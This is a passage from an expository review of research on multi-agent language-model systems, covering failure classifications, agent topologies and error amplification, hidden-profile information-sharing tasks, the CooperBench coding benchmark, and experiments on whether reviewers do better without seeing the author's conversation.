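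A count also needs to be compared with successful runs. If agents repeat steps just as often in those runs, repetition wastes tokens but doesn't explain why teams fail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a later classification, based only on runs with several rounds of discussion and a wrong final answer. Its authors chose these runs to study how errors spread and how teams reach a false consensus, and they acknowledge that this leaves out problems in correct runs. They also allow several labels per failure because causes often interact.

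Using a language model to label failures adds further uncertainty. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tools for testing agent teams, used three additional models to judge why runs had failed. The judges sometimes chose different causes even though they had the same final response, correct answer and definitions. They saw only the end of each run, which made their task harder in one respect than judging from the full trace.

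A better way to find a cause is to change one part of the system and run it again. Cemri and colleagues tried two separate repairs in ChatDev. In one, they rewrote the role instructions so that a subordinate agent could no longer end a discussion without its superior's agreement. In the other, they replaced the fixed sequence of work with a loop that ended only when a senior agent confirmed that the program met all requirements or the loop reached a maximum number of rounds.

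On a set of small programming projects, ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the new instructions and to 40.6% with the loop. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 projects, so each repair added only a few successes. Even with the loop, more than half of the projects failed.

The AG2 team had two agents that solved school mathematics problems. The researchers gave it a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer, and tried a new team with a solver, a coder and a verifier.

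| Model | Original pair | Clearer prompt | New team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| GPT-4o | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The prompt improved results by about five percentage points with both models. The new team improved them about as much with GPT-4o, but its gain with GPT-4 was too small to distinguish from chance.

All of these repairs gave agents clearer instructions or more checking, and the loop in ChatDev also gave them more attempts. The results from Cemri and colleagues support better instructions and verification, but provide little guidance on how much context to share, because they did not test changing only what each agent could read.

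### Five ways to arrange the agents

Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and MIT, varied the topology, meaning the pattern of who can send messages to whom. They compared five arrangements:

- *Single agent*: one agent does the whole task.
- *Independent*: three agents work without any contact. An aggregator joins their outputs but doesn't compare them or take a vote.
- *Centralised*: an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds. The three exchange messages only with the orchestrator.
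- *Decentralised*: three agents debate for three rounds, each able to message all the others, and then settle on an answer.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange a limited number of messages with one another.

The decentralised arrangement resembles AutoGen's group chat, and the centralised one resembles an orchestrator with subagents.

An early version of *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) covered 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement of agents and a benchmark. The latest version covers 260, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tested on four benchmarks and eight of those models tested on two more. The models range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now several generations old.

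Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and tools the same across arrangements. They also report matching the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Otherwise, a team could score higher simply by using more tokens.

However, the match appears to be incomplete. The single agent and the centralised team succeeded almost equally often, but the single agent had 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens on the paper's scale and the team had 21.5, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens in total. Perhaps the 4,800 tokens don't include messages between agents. The paper also reports matching the maximum number of iterations, but its appendix lists 10 for the single agent and 27 for three debating agents (three per agent in each of three rounds).

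### Results by type of task

The table shows how much each team's success rate differs from the single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's rate. For example, +81% is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
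| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Averaged over all benchmarks and team arrangements, the change was −0.3%, which conceals very large gains and losses.

Judging by the logs, the financial tasks probably suited teams because each agent could start its part without the others' results. A single agent searched the news, then looked at company filings, and ran out of capacity to explore either in depth. In a centralised team, one agent covered news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effects on the company's operations.

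In PlanCraft, a single agent could make an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the ingredients into place and crafting it. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up a recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team spent its budget on unnecessary reports. The hybrid team did best of the teams, but still performed 39% worse than the single agent.

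These two results fit the rule Anthropic and Cognition had nearly agreed on, that a team helps when the work divides into parts that need little from each other. The software repair results fit less well, because Cognition's original argument implies a clear loss for teams on coding tasks, but the centralised and decentralised teams lost only 3% and 5%. With 20 tasks per configuration on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, one extra success changes a model's score by five percentage points, and Kim and colleagues put the typical uncertainty at about 20 points either way.

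### Did agents do better when they read each other's work?

The independent and decentralised teams both had three agents, but only the decentralised agents could read each other's messages. The decentralised teams did better on five of the six benchmarks. On web research, they scored 9% higher than the single agent, while the independent teams scored 35% lower.

This seems to count against Song's principle that restricting information produces more reliable results, but the arrangements differed in more than how much information the agents shared. The debating agents also had more turns to correct themselves and had to agree on an answer, while the independent agents' outputs went to an aggregator that didn't look for contradictions. In Song's scheme, the final agent compares all three analyses. None of the five arrangements does this unless the agents have already been in contact or an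 orchestrator directs them.

The centralised and decentralised teams can be compared more fairly because they took almost the same number of turns. Letting all agents message each other worked slightly better on four benchmarks, and routing everything through an orchestrator worked slightly better on two.

Kim and colleagues also labelled errors in the logs, including "context omission", in which an agent failed to use a fact established earlier in the task. The rate of context omission was between 15.8% and 25.2% at baseline, 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. Teams with an orchestrator seem to have kept track of facts better than teams that debated, even though every agent in a debate could see every message. These rates aren't comparable with MAST's 2.8% for lost history, because MAST's figure is a share of all failures and uses a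 narrower definition.

The study doesn't test what happens when researchers deliberately give each agent different facts, which other experiments have done.

### When a single agent is already good enough

The finding that Kim and colleagues consider most reliable is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. GPT-5 nano, a small model, repaired 5% of the SWE-bench programs alone and 25% to 35% in teams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 75% alone but 55% to 70% in teams. On the two benchmarks added in the latest version, the 45% rule matched the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

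The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers fitted a regression, a formula that predicts success from features of the model, the task and the team. When they repeated the analysis to allow for similarities between results from the same benchmark, the single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor (p = 0.004). But its coefficient is positive, which means that systems do better on tasks where a single agent also does well.

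The separate term testing whether extra agents help less when the single agent is strong did not remain significant (p = 0.105). Chance could also produce part of the pattern. If a single agent happens to do badly on a sample of 20 tasks, teams given the same tasks will tend to look better by comparison.

The regression is also a limited guide to choosing a team. It explains about 37% of the variation in success on configurations held back from the fitting. A much simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. Kim and colleagues report that their full formula identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-back configurations. But when they applied it to three newer models on web research, it predicted each time that the hybrid team would be best, and the hybrid never was.

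The evidence against isolated agents is also mixed for those newer models. Working independently lowered success by 22% for GPT-5.2, but raised it by 11% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

### Turns and messages

A turn is one exchange in which an agent reasons and responds. Kim and colleagues report these averages for each arrangement:

| | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
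|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Messages per turn | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Trace-level error factor | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The hybrid team took more than six times as many turns as the single agent and succeeded slightly less often. If every arrangement really had 4,800 reasoning tokens, the single agent could use about 670 per turn, the centralised team 170 and the hybrid team 110. Kim and colleagues use this smaller number of tokens per turn to explain why teams struggle on tasks with many tools.

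Multiplying turns by messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task for each of the three teams that communicate, so the study varied who could talk to whom much more than how much they said. If these averages are right, the hybrid team's extra turns can't have come from extra messages.

The paper presents the table as covering all six benchmarks, but the single agent's 46.6% is its average over the original four. Its average over all six is 45.5%. At least some of the table's figures therefore seem to come from the earlier version, and the turn counts may too.

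Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve for the number of turns T in a system of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The researchers conclude that teams reach a hard limit beyond three or four agents, because each agent has too little budget left for its own reasoning. But they fitted the curve to averages for only a few arrangements, and with three agents, turns ranged from 11.4 to 26.1 depending on the topology. In their own test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

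*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes such limits to how much the agents read. In its system, ScaleMAS, agents publish messages for others to build on, but each agent limits how much it reads. Nobody assigns subtasks. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, performance kept improving up to 128 agents, and more of the correct answers combined evidence found by different agents.

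ScaleMAS also coped well with a broken agent. The researchers took a group of seven working agents and added one that returned only error messages. The group's score stayed at 19.4%. The broken agent published nothing, so the others had nothing false to read. This test did not cover agents that publish plausible mistakes, which other experiments have studied by planting errors.

These results support giving the team a common store but limiting what each agent reads from it, much as MetaGPT's subscriptions do. They don't support isolating the agents, because the gains depended on agents using each other's findings.

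### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The best-known numbers from Kim and colleagues are the error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. The 17.2 can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, and a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The latest version keeps both numbers but distinguishes two factors. The *task-level* factor is a ratio of failure rates:

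task-level factor = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

Kim and colleagues put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table above give 1.18 for independent agents (63.0% ÷ 53.4%) and 1.01 for the centralised team (53.7% ÷ 53.4%).

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are *trace-level* factors. The paper defines these as the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the logs, but gives no formula. Elsewhere it describes the same numbers as errors that spread unchecked into the final output, which is a different quantity.

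Neither description fits the other results well. Independent agents have by far the highest factor, but they don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues recorded a coordination failure rate of 0% for them. They also took only 58% more turns than the single agent. When the researchers measured factual errors directly, independent agents made 4.6% more than a single agent, while teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer on average. These modest differences are a better basis for comparing the arrangements than the factor of 17.2.

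The regression gives no sign that the trace-level factor itself affects success. Neither its main effect (p = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332) is significant. A higher factor was associated with lower success where the single agent was strong (p = 0.022), but that result is no longer significant after the researchers' correction for testing 19 terms at once.

This doesn't establish that spreading errors are harmless. Every run with the same arrangement received the same factor, so the regression had only five distinct values and can't reliably separate error amplification from the other differences between the arrangements.

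### Four subtasks and a checker

A simple calculation shows how checking can reduce errors without relying on the disputed factors. Suppose the to-do application has four parts, each with a 5% chance of containing an error, and one error is enough to spoil the whole program. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance that at least one part is wrong is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^4 = 18.5%

Now add a checker that catches and corrects three errors in four. An error survives in each part with a probability of 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, and the chance that the program fails is:

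1 − (1 − 0.0125)^4 = 4.9%

Banu (2026) derives the general version of these formulas in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a preprint comparing agent software with gene regulation. With n subtasks, each with an error rate p, and a checker that catches a share d of the errors, the failure rate is 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n. Without a checker, the failure rate is at most n times the error rate of one subtask, so four subtasks could never produce a factor of 17.2.

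In the example, checking cuts the failure rate by a factor of 3.8, and the ratio of Kim and colleagues' two factors, 17.2 and 4.4, is 3.9. The similarity is a coincidence, since the example's error rate and detection rate are made up. Banu also warns against using the two factors in the formulas. However, the preprint still describes them as ratios of failure rates, a definition that the latest version of the study uses only for the task-level factor.

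A single agent that completed all four parts with the same error rate would also fail 18.5% of the time. Dividing the work among agents increases failures only if it raises the error rate of each part, for example because a programmer no longer sees the rule about empty titles, or if it creates new errors when the parts are combined.

The errors may also be correlated. If all four parts rely on the same outdated library, they are likely to be wrong together. This lowers the chance that at least one part fails, but a checker that looks for disagreement between the parts would miss the shared error.

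The benefit depends most on how many errors the checker catches. The failure rate rises from 4.9% to 14.2% if the checker's catch rate falls to one error in four, whether because it read the programmers' claims that their parts work or because nobody gave it the specification.

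## When each agent holds part of the facts

In experiments that give each agent different facts, teams often fail because an agent doesn't share a fact that only it has, even when every agent is free to speak and reads everything the others write.

In 1985, the social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus found that human groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows, and so miss decisions that depend on facts that only individual members know. Researchers now use their experiment, the hidden-profile task, to test language models.

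### A choice between two designs

Suppose the to-do team has to decide where to store the user's tasks. Design A keeps them in a file on the user's phone, and design B keeps them in an online database.

| Fact | Planner | Programmer | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is quicker to build | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| A costs nothing to run | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| A works without the internet | Knows | Knows | Knows |
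| The customer wants the same list on a phone and a laptop | – | – | Knows |

The first three facts favour A, but the fourth rules it out, so one agent with all four facts would choose B. In the team, the planner and the programmer both propose A, for reasons the tester knows are true. The tester may then agree without mentioning the laptop, or assume that the others have already taken it into account.

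Simple arithmetic accounts for part of the problem. If each agent has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows, the chance that a fact known to k agents comes up is:

1 − (1 − 0.4)^k

If each agent independently has a 40% chance of mentioning a fact it knows, a fact all three agents know has a 78.4% chance of coming up, compared with 40% for a fact only the tester knows. Agents can also confirm and repeat a fact they share, but no other agent can confirm the tester's fact. Once the agents all seem to agree, they have little reason to look for more information.

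This example is easier than a strict hidden-profile task, in which no member can find the answer alone. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a strict task in which four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City and East Town are ready for evacuees and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The leaders need all four private facts to work out that the bridge and the tunnel are both unsafe, which leaves the road to North Hill.

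### Results for 15 models

Li and colleagues assembled 65 such tasks, most of them for four agents, and tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Teams with divided facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Random guessing among three options would score about 33%, so the average team did no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% in teams and 98.1% with all the facts. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

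Each agent read all the earlier messages before it spoke, as in AutoGen's group chat. Song's phrase about maximising information sharing could mislead, because sending every message to every agent still doesn't share a fact that no agent has written down.

People have the same weakness. Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, while people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4%. On the same tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 teams rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4.1 with all the facts.

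The benchmark shows that teams can fail in this way, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only the 57 of 200 candidates in which partial facts misled GPT-4.1 and complete facts led it to the right answer.

Larger groups generally did worse. GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four and 2.3% in groups of seven. But each group size had different tasks, with only five for the largest groups, and larger groups also had more separate facts to combine.

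### Asking agents to share

Instructions helped only partly. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 agents on the three tasks they had also given to people. Agents told to cooperate scored 20.0%, those told that other agents might have different information scored 36.7%, and those told to share everything scored 46.7%. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either, since accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell at 20. The standard instructions also limited each turn to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged agents from listing what they knew.

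The researchers then tried stronger measures on 18 tasks:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts added to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the structured exchange, each agent spends two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Before voting, it sums up the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

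The gains may be smaller than they look, because the scores for free discussion are oddly low. Elsewhere in the same paper, GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the 58 four-agent tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on all 65. The scores in the bottom row are still close to perfect, so these agents could combine the facts once they had them, but they failed to bring them up.

Making one agent argue against the others is a less reliable remedy. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

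### Which losses matter

Agents can easily share everything they know when each has only a handful of facts. With more material, they have to select or condense it. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested where selecting and condensing go wrong, using small open-weight models and tasks with known correct probabilities.

Some messages can't carry the necessary information, however careful the sender is. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the supplier delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever connector it has seen. Chu and Shen measure what is lost by comparing the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains after each kind of message:

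loss = H(Y | probabilities) − H(Y | facts) = 1 bit − 0 bits = 1 bit

The names of the two connectors are enough to answer the question, but the two estimates don't help. In a fuller version with capacity and temperature requirements, combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, and passing on the specifications gave 60 out of 60. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as combining probabilities, since 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible.

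Agents can share probabilities without the raw readings behind them when each has an independent clue about the same thing. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and three agents each read a different sensor that is right 70% of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports a 70% chance, which is odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, or a 92.7% chance of a fault. If all three agents have also read the same inspection report, the calculation must count that report only once.

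Agents can also send the wrong facts because they don't know what the receiving agent needs. In another test, one agent had an error code and another had a manual of 16 or 64 entries. With a limit of 64 tokens for messages, the team answered all 100 questions correctly when the first agent sent the code before the second replied. When the second agent didn't have the code and sent its entries in order until it ran out of space, the team got 74 right. Sending the code first made no difference once a more compact format let the whole manual fit.

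An agent can answer incorrectly even when the message it receives is complete. Given a compressed manual of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model had everything it needed but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right when the researchers gave it more room to reason.

### Passing on a recommendation or a probability

Agents often report only what they would do. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show how this can hide the information a colleague needs. In their model, three hidden values a, b and c are each +1 or −1, and the probability that option X is better than option Y is:

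0.5 + 0.20a + 0.15ab + 0.10abc

One agent, Alice, knows a and c, and the other, Bob, knows b. Suppose a = +1, b = −1 and c = +1, so the probability is 0.45 and they should choose Y.

1. Alice doesn't know b, so the last two terms average out to zero. Her estimate is 0.70, and she recommends X.
2. Bob infers that a = +1. His estimate is 0.55, so he also recommends X.
3. Bob would have recommended X if b had been +1 too, so Alice learns nothing and repeats her mistake.

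If they exchange probabilities instead, Alice can infer from Bob's 55% that b = −1, and she switches to Y. When they exchange only recommendations, they choose wrongly in a quarter of all cases.

This works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, the things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested language models on a maze task designed to measure the "collaboration gap", the drop in performance when models that can solve a problem alone have to solve it together. Two agents each saw half of a small maze and exchanged messages about the next move.

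For three of the four models, including GPT-5, stated probabilities worked about as well as recommendations alone, or worse. The researchers then trained a small correction program on 100 other mazes. With corrected probabilities, the average success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model. Part of this gain arose because the correct move in the mazes was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, a simple rule against moving up or left helped about as much as the correction.

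Passing on each agent's full response worked worst. Both models tested had success rates close to zero, although GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. A longer message can therefore be less useful than a few well-chosen numbers. This doesn't refute Cognition's advice to share full traces, because a response can leave out the agent's half of the map.

### Correct answers with a wrong record

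A team can also reach the right decision while its shared notes are wrong. Suppose the to-do team correctly chooses the online database, but its notes still list the customer's laptops as Windows machines when they are Macs. The choice of storage doesn't depend on the operating system, so nobody notices the error until an agent starts on the laptop version.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, measured this problem with medical and disaster-response cases. They divided the facts among several agents, gave one agent misleading evidence and added false statements to the notes all agents could read. They then scored the team's answer, its final record of the facts and whether it identified the misleading source.

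Averaged over seven models and three sets of cases, teams answered 64.7% of questions correctly but scored 43.1% for the record and 14.3% for finding the source. The gap remained with stronger models. On one set of medical cases, GPT-5 scored 86.2% for answers and 33.2% for the record.

Dividing facts among agents did harm even when every fact was true. On medical cases that required private evidence, GPT-4o's answer accuracy fell from 91.0% to 79.7%. Its score for the record fell further, from 88.7% to 58.3%, so checking only the answers would have missed most of the loss.

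The false facts often stayed in the record because the question didn't involve them. They appeared in fewer than 20% of explanations for correct answers but in more than 60% of those for wrong ones. To see what happened when agents reused the record, the researchers took 100 cases with a correct answer and a partly false record and asked for a full clinical plan for each. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the true facts, although some differences may be ordinary variation between plans.

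Teams did better when they checked conflicting claims against one another's evidence and removed unsupported statements before answering. Compared with ordinary discussion, this improved the record by an average of 82.9% and answers by 17.6%. The same check would be useful before a crew saves its conclusions to memory.

### Two programmers, one codebase

Programming adds a difficulty that hidden-profile tasks lack, because agents create new facts as they work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents are given different features to add to the same program. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time, but neither sees the other's assignment or code. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

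Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, with each agent writing one of two features, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent writing both. The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts between edits but had no significant effect on success. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still choose incompatible values or behaviour.

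Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the largest share, 42%, one agent had clearly described its plans, but its partner carried on as if the work didn't exist. Most of these failures would therefore have happened even if the agents had exchanged every necessary fact.

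Scores have since risen. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published a rerun with GPT-5.5 that also included a team whose lead agent combined both sets of changes. In September, *Relic* (2026) added a system in which two agents turn repeated problems into rules that software then enforces. It also excluded 183 pairs from the benchmark that were judged faulty or ambiguous.

| Arrangement | Model | All pairs | 469 remaining pairs |
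|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes both features | GPT-5.5 | 56% | – |
| Two equals share code through Git | GPT-5.5 | 51% | 59.1% |
| Lead and member share a task list and notes | GPT-5.5 | 62% | 74.4% |
| *Relic* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | 79.1% |

The 60% counts several dozen pairs without a result as failures, so *Relic*'s lead over the GPT-5.5 team depends on excluding those pairs. The two systems also used different models. In a check on 47 pairs where every agent used Claude Opus 4.6, *Relic* passed 28, a single agent passed 26, and two ordinary agents working as equals passed 13. *Relic*'s rules made up for the loss from splitting the work but added little beyond that.

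In one task from the excluded pairs, the missing fact was simpler. The public description called a setting "compress", but the hidden test used "compression". Neither agent had the right name, so no message between them could have supplied it.

Shared notes seem to help the team with a lead. In a smaller test, that team passed 31 of 50 pairs with its full setup, 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the notes. When the two agents of equal rank shared only code, they ended up with identical changes in 32% of pairs, often because both had copied one feature and lost the other.

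### What agents have to pass on

In the storage decision, the tester has to tell the other agents what the customer wants. If it said only "I prefer B", the others could outvote it, and if it said only "B is 60% likely to be right", they would not know which of their own assumptions to reconsider. An agent can share a probability in place of facts only when its evidence is independent of the other agents' evidence and its probabilities are calibrated. Design decisions rarely meet both conditions.

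The agent with the facts also needs to know what decision they will inform. An orchestrator can state the decision in its brief, or let the agent that needs a fact ask for it, as CrewAI's question tool does. When each agent has only a few facts, it is safer for the program to collect them all before discussion starts. Withholding information accounted for less than 1% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded, but annotators can easily miss a fact that never appears in the conversation.

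Agents that build parts of the same program also have to pass on their decisions, preferably in a form that others can check. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), agents worked one after another, and each received the previous agent's code. In one set of 14 pairs, the second agent often broke the first one's feature. Successes in this set rose from 5 to 8 when the first agent also supplied a test that the second had to keep passing. In two other sets, where this fault was rare or absent, the extra work reduced the number of successes by one each.

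None of this requires agents to share their verdicts. The hidden-profile experiments don't count against Song's scheme, which keeps only the analysts' interpretations private, but they do count against keeping facts private too. A reviewer without the information about the customer's laptop could reach its verdict independently and still be wrong to approve design A.

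## Reviewers who see, or do not see, earlier work

A reviewer needs the facts about a task, but it may judge the result less well after reading how the author reached it. Song's principle of restricting information came from this idea. Song tested it in three papers in March 2026, then audited the data for a fourth paper in October and withdrew part of the original result.

### Why a reviewer may repeat the author's mistake

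Suppose the programmer in the to-do team writes a delete function that finds tasks by title, and says in the conversation that no two tasks share a title. A tester that has read this may only try lists where every title is different. A tester that sees only the specification and the code has to work out how the program tells tasks apart, so it is more likely to try two tasks with the same title.

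*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) draws on earlier research to explain why seeing the conversation that produced a document could weaken a model's review of it. Language models give too much weight to what they read first, and they tend to agree with others and to prefer text they wrote themselves. Ken Tsui tested 14 models and found that they often missed errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when these seemed to come from outside. The conversation's length could also weaken the review, since it can exceed 50,000 tokens, while a reviewer in a fresh session typically reads 5,000 or fewer.

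A fresh session removes all these influences at once. If it improves a review, the improvement doesn't reveal which of them was the problem.

### Scoring a review

Song scores reviews with F1, which Wu and colleagues also used to compare systems that flag unsafe code. It combines *precision*, the share of findings that are correct, with *recall*, the share of errors found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

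Suppose the to-do application has five errors. The tester reports four errors, and two of them are real. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is 44%.

Suppose a second review finds one more real error and adds four false alarms. Precision falls to 3 out of 8, or 37.5%, recall rises to 60%, and F1 falls to 46%. With five added false alarms instead of four, F1 would be 43%. F1 gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms, but a developer may gladly dismiss five false alarms to catch one serious bug.

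### Song's first three experiments

For the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each, 150 in total. One function for counting business days, for example, left out Sundays but not Saturdays. Claude then reviewed each artifact three times under each of four conditions, which made 360 reviews. Song originally reported these F1 scores:

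- *Fresh session*, with only the artifact: 28.6%
- *Same session*, with the conversation that produced the artifact: 24.6%
- *New session with the request*, but without the rest of the conversation: 23.8%
- *Second review in the same session*, with the first review still visible: 21.7%

A program matched findings to the planted errors by location, wording and type. It counted real errors that Song hadn't planted as false alarms, which may partly explain the low scores.

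Song then tested whether a second round would help (*More Rounds, More Noise*, 2026). Every review took place in a fresh session, but the amount of information the second reviewer received from the first round varied. The table gives averages per artifact. Song had improved the matching program by then, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

| Review | Planted errors found (of 5) | False alarms | Duplicates | F1 |
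|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Second round, artifact only | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |
| Second round, with the first reviewer's questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3% |
| Second round, with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |

In a second round, reviewers found a few more errors and raised many more false alarms. Song suggests that reviewers invent faults when they are asked to look again and few real ones remain. But among the two-round reviews, the one that gave reviewers the most information scored highest, and the one that gave them the least scored lowest. This fits poorly with a general principle that restricting information makes results more reliable.

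Part of that difference comes from the scoring. Song counted repeated findings against precision, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the first round will repeat some of its findings. Without this penalty, the averages in the table give an F1 of about 41% for one round, 35% for a second round with the artifact only, and 37% for a second round with questions and answers. One round still scores highest, but the advantage of including the questions and answers shrinks by half.

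In early trials, reviewers that saw the author's answers sometimes criticised those answers instead of the artifact. When Song told them not to, false alarms fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

Song reported the third experiment, a pilot on three of the artifacts, in the same paper as the claim about the frameworks. A verifier read the first reviewer's findings and reasoning, and had to confirm or reject each finding. It confirmed all 15, and a "director" agent then accepted them all, so F1 stayed at 32.9%. With 15 findings and 15 planted errors, that score means about five findings matched planted errors. The verifier therefore seems to have approved about ten that did not, although some of those may have been real faults.

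Song blamed the verifier's exposure to earlier conclusions. But the pilot had no second verifier that assessed the same findings without seeing the reasoning, so Claude may simply have been a lenient judge.

### The audit

In October, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reported an audit of the earlier data and excluded one run of the same-session review. The files for the first experiment held transcribed findings, not the model's raw output. For this run, 92% of the descriptions also appeared word for word inside the script that had created the files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited reviews. The revised version of Song's first paper gives the F1 scores for each run:

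| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| New session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second review in the same session | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The excluded run had the lowest score of the three same-session runs. Without it, the same-session average rises to 27.1%, and the fresh session's advantage falls from 4 points to 1.5 (p = 0.26), a difference that chance could easily produce. The original significance test used only the first run, which was the only one in which the fresh session came first.

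In the one comparison that survived the audit, a review in a fresh session scored higher than a second review in the same session, at 28.6% against 21.7% (p = 0.004 after correction for several tests). But even here, reviewers in fresh sessions mostly wrote in English and those in the original session mostly in Korean, while the matching program looked for words from Korean descriptions. Song doesn't know which group this favoured.

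Song also measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. Two fresh-session reviews overlapped by 52.2% on average, and a fresh-session review overlapped with a same-session one by 59.9%. If reviewing in the author's conversation had made Claude miss particular errors, the second figure should have been lower than the first.

### A review by a different model

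For the October paper, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 540 reviews of the same artifacts without having seen the original conversation. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3%, but its lead over Claude in a fresh session was not significant.

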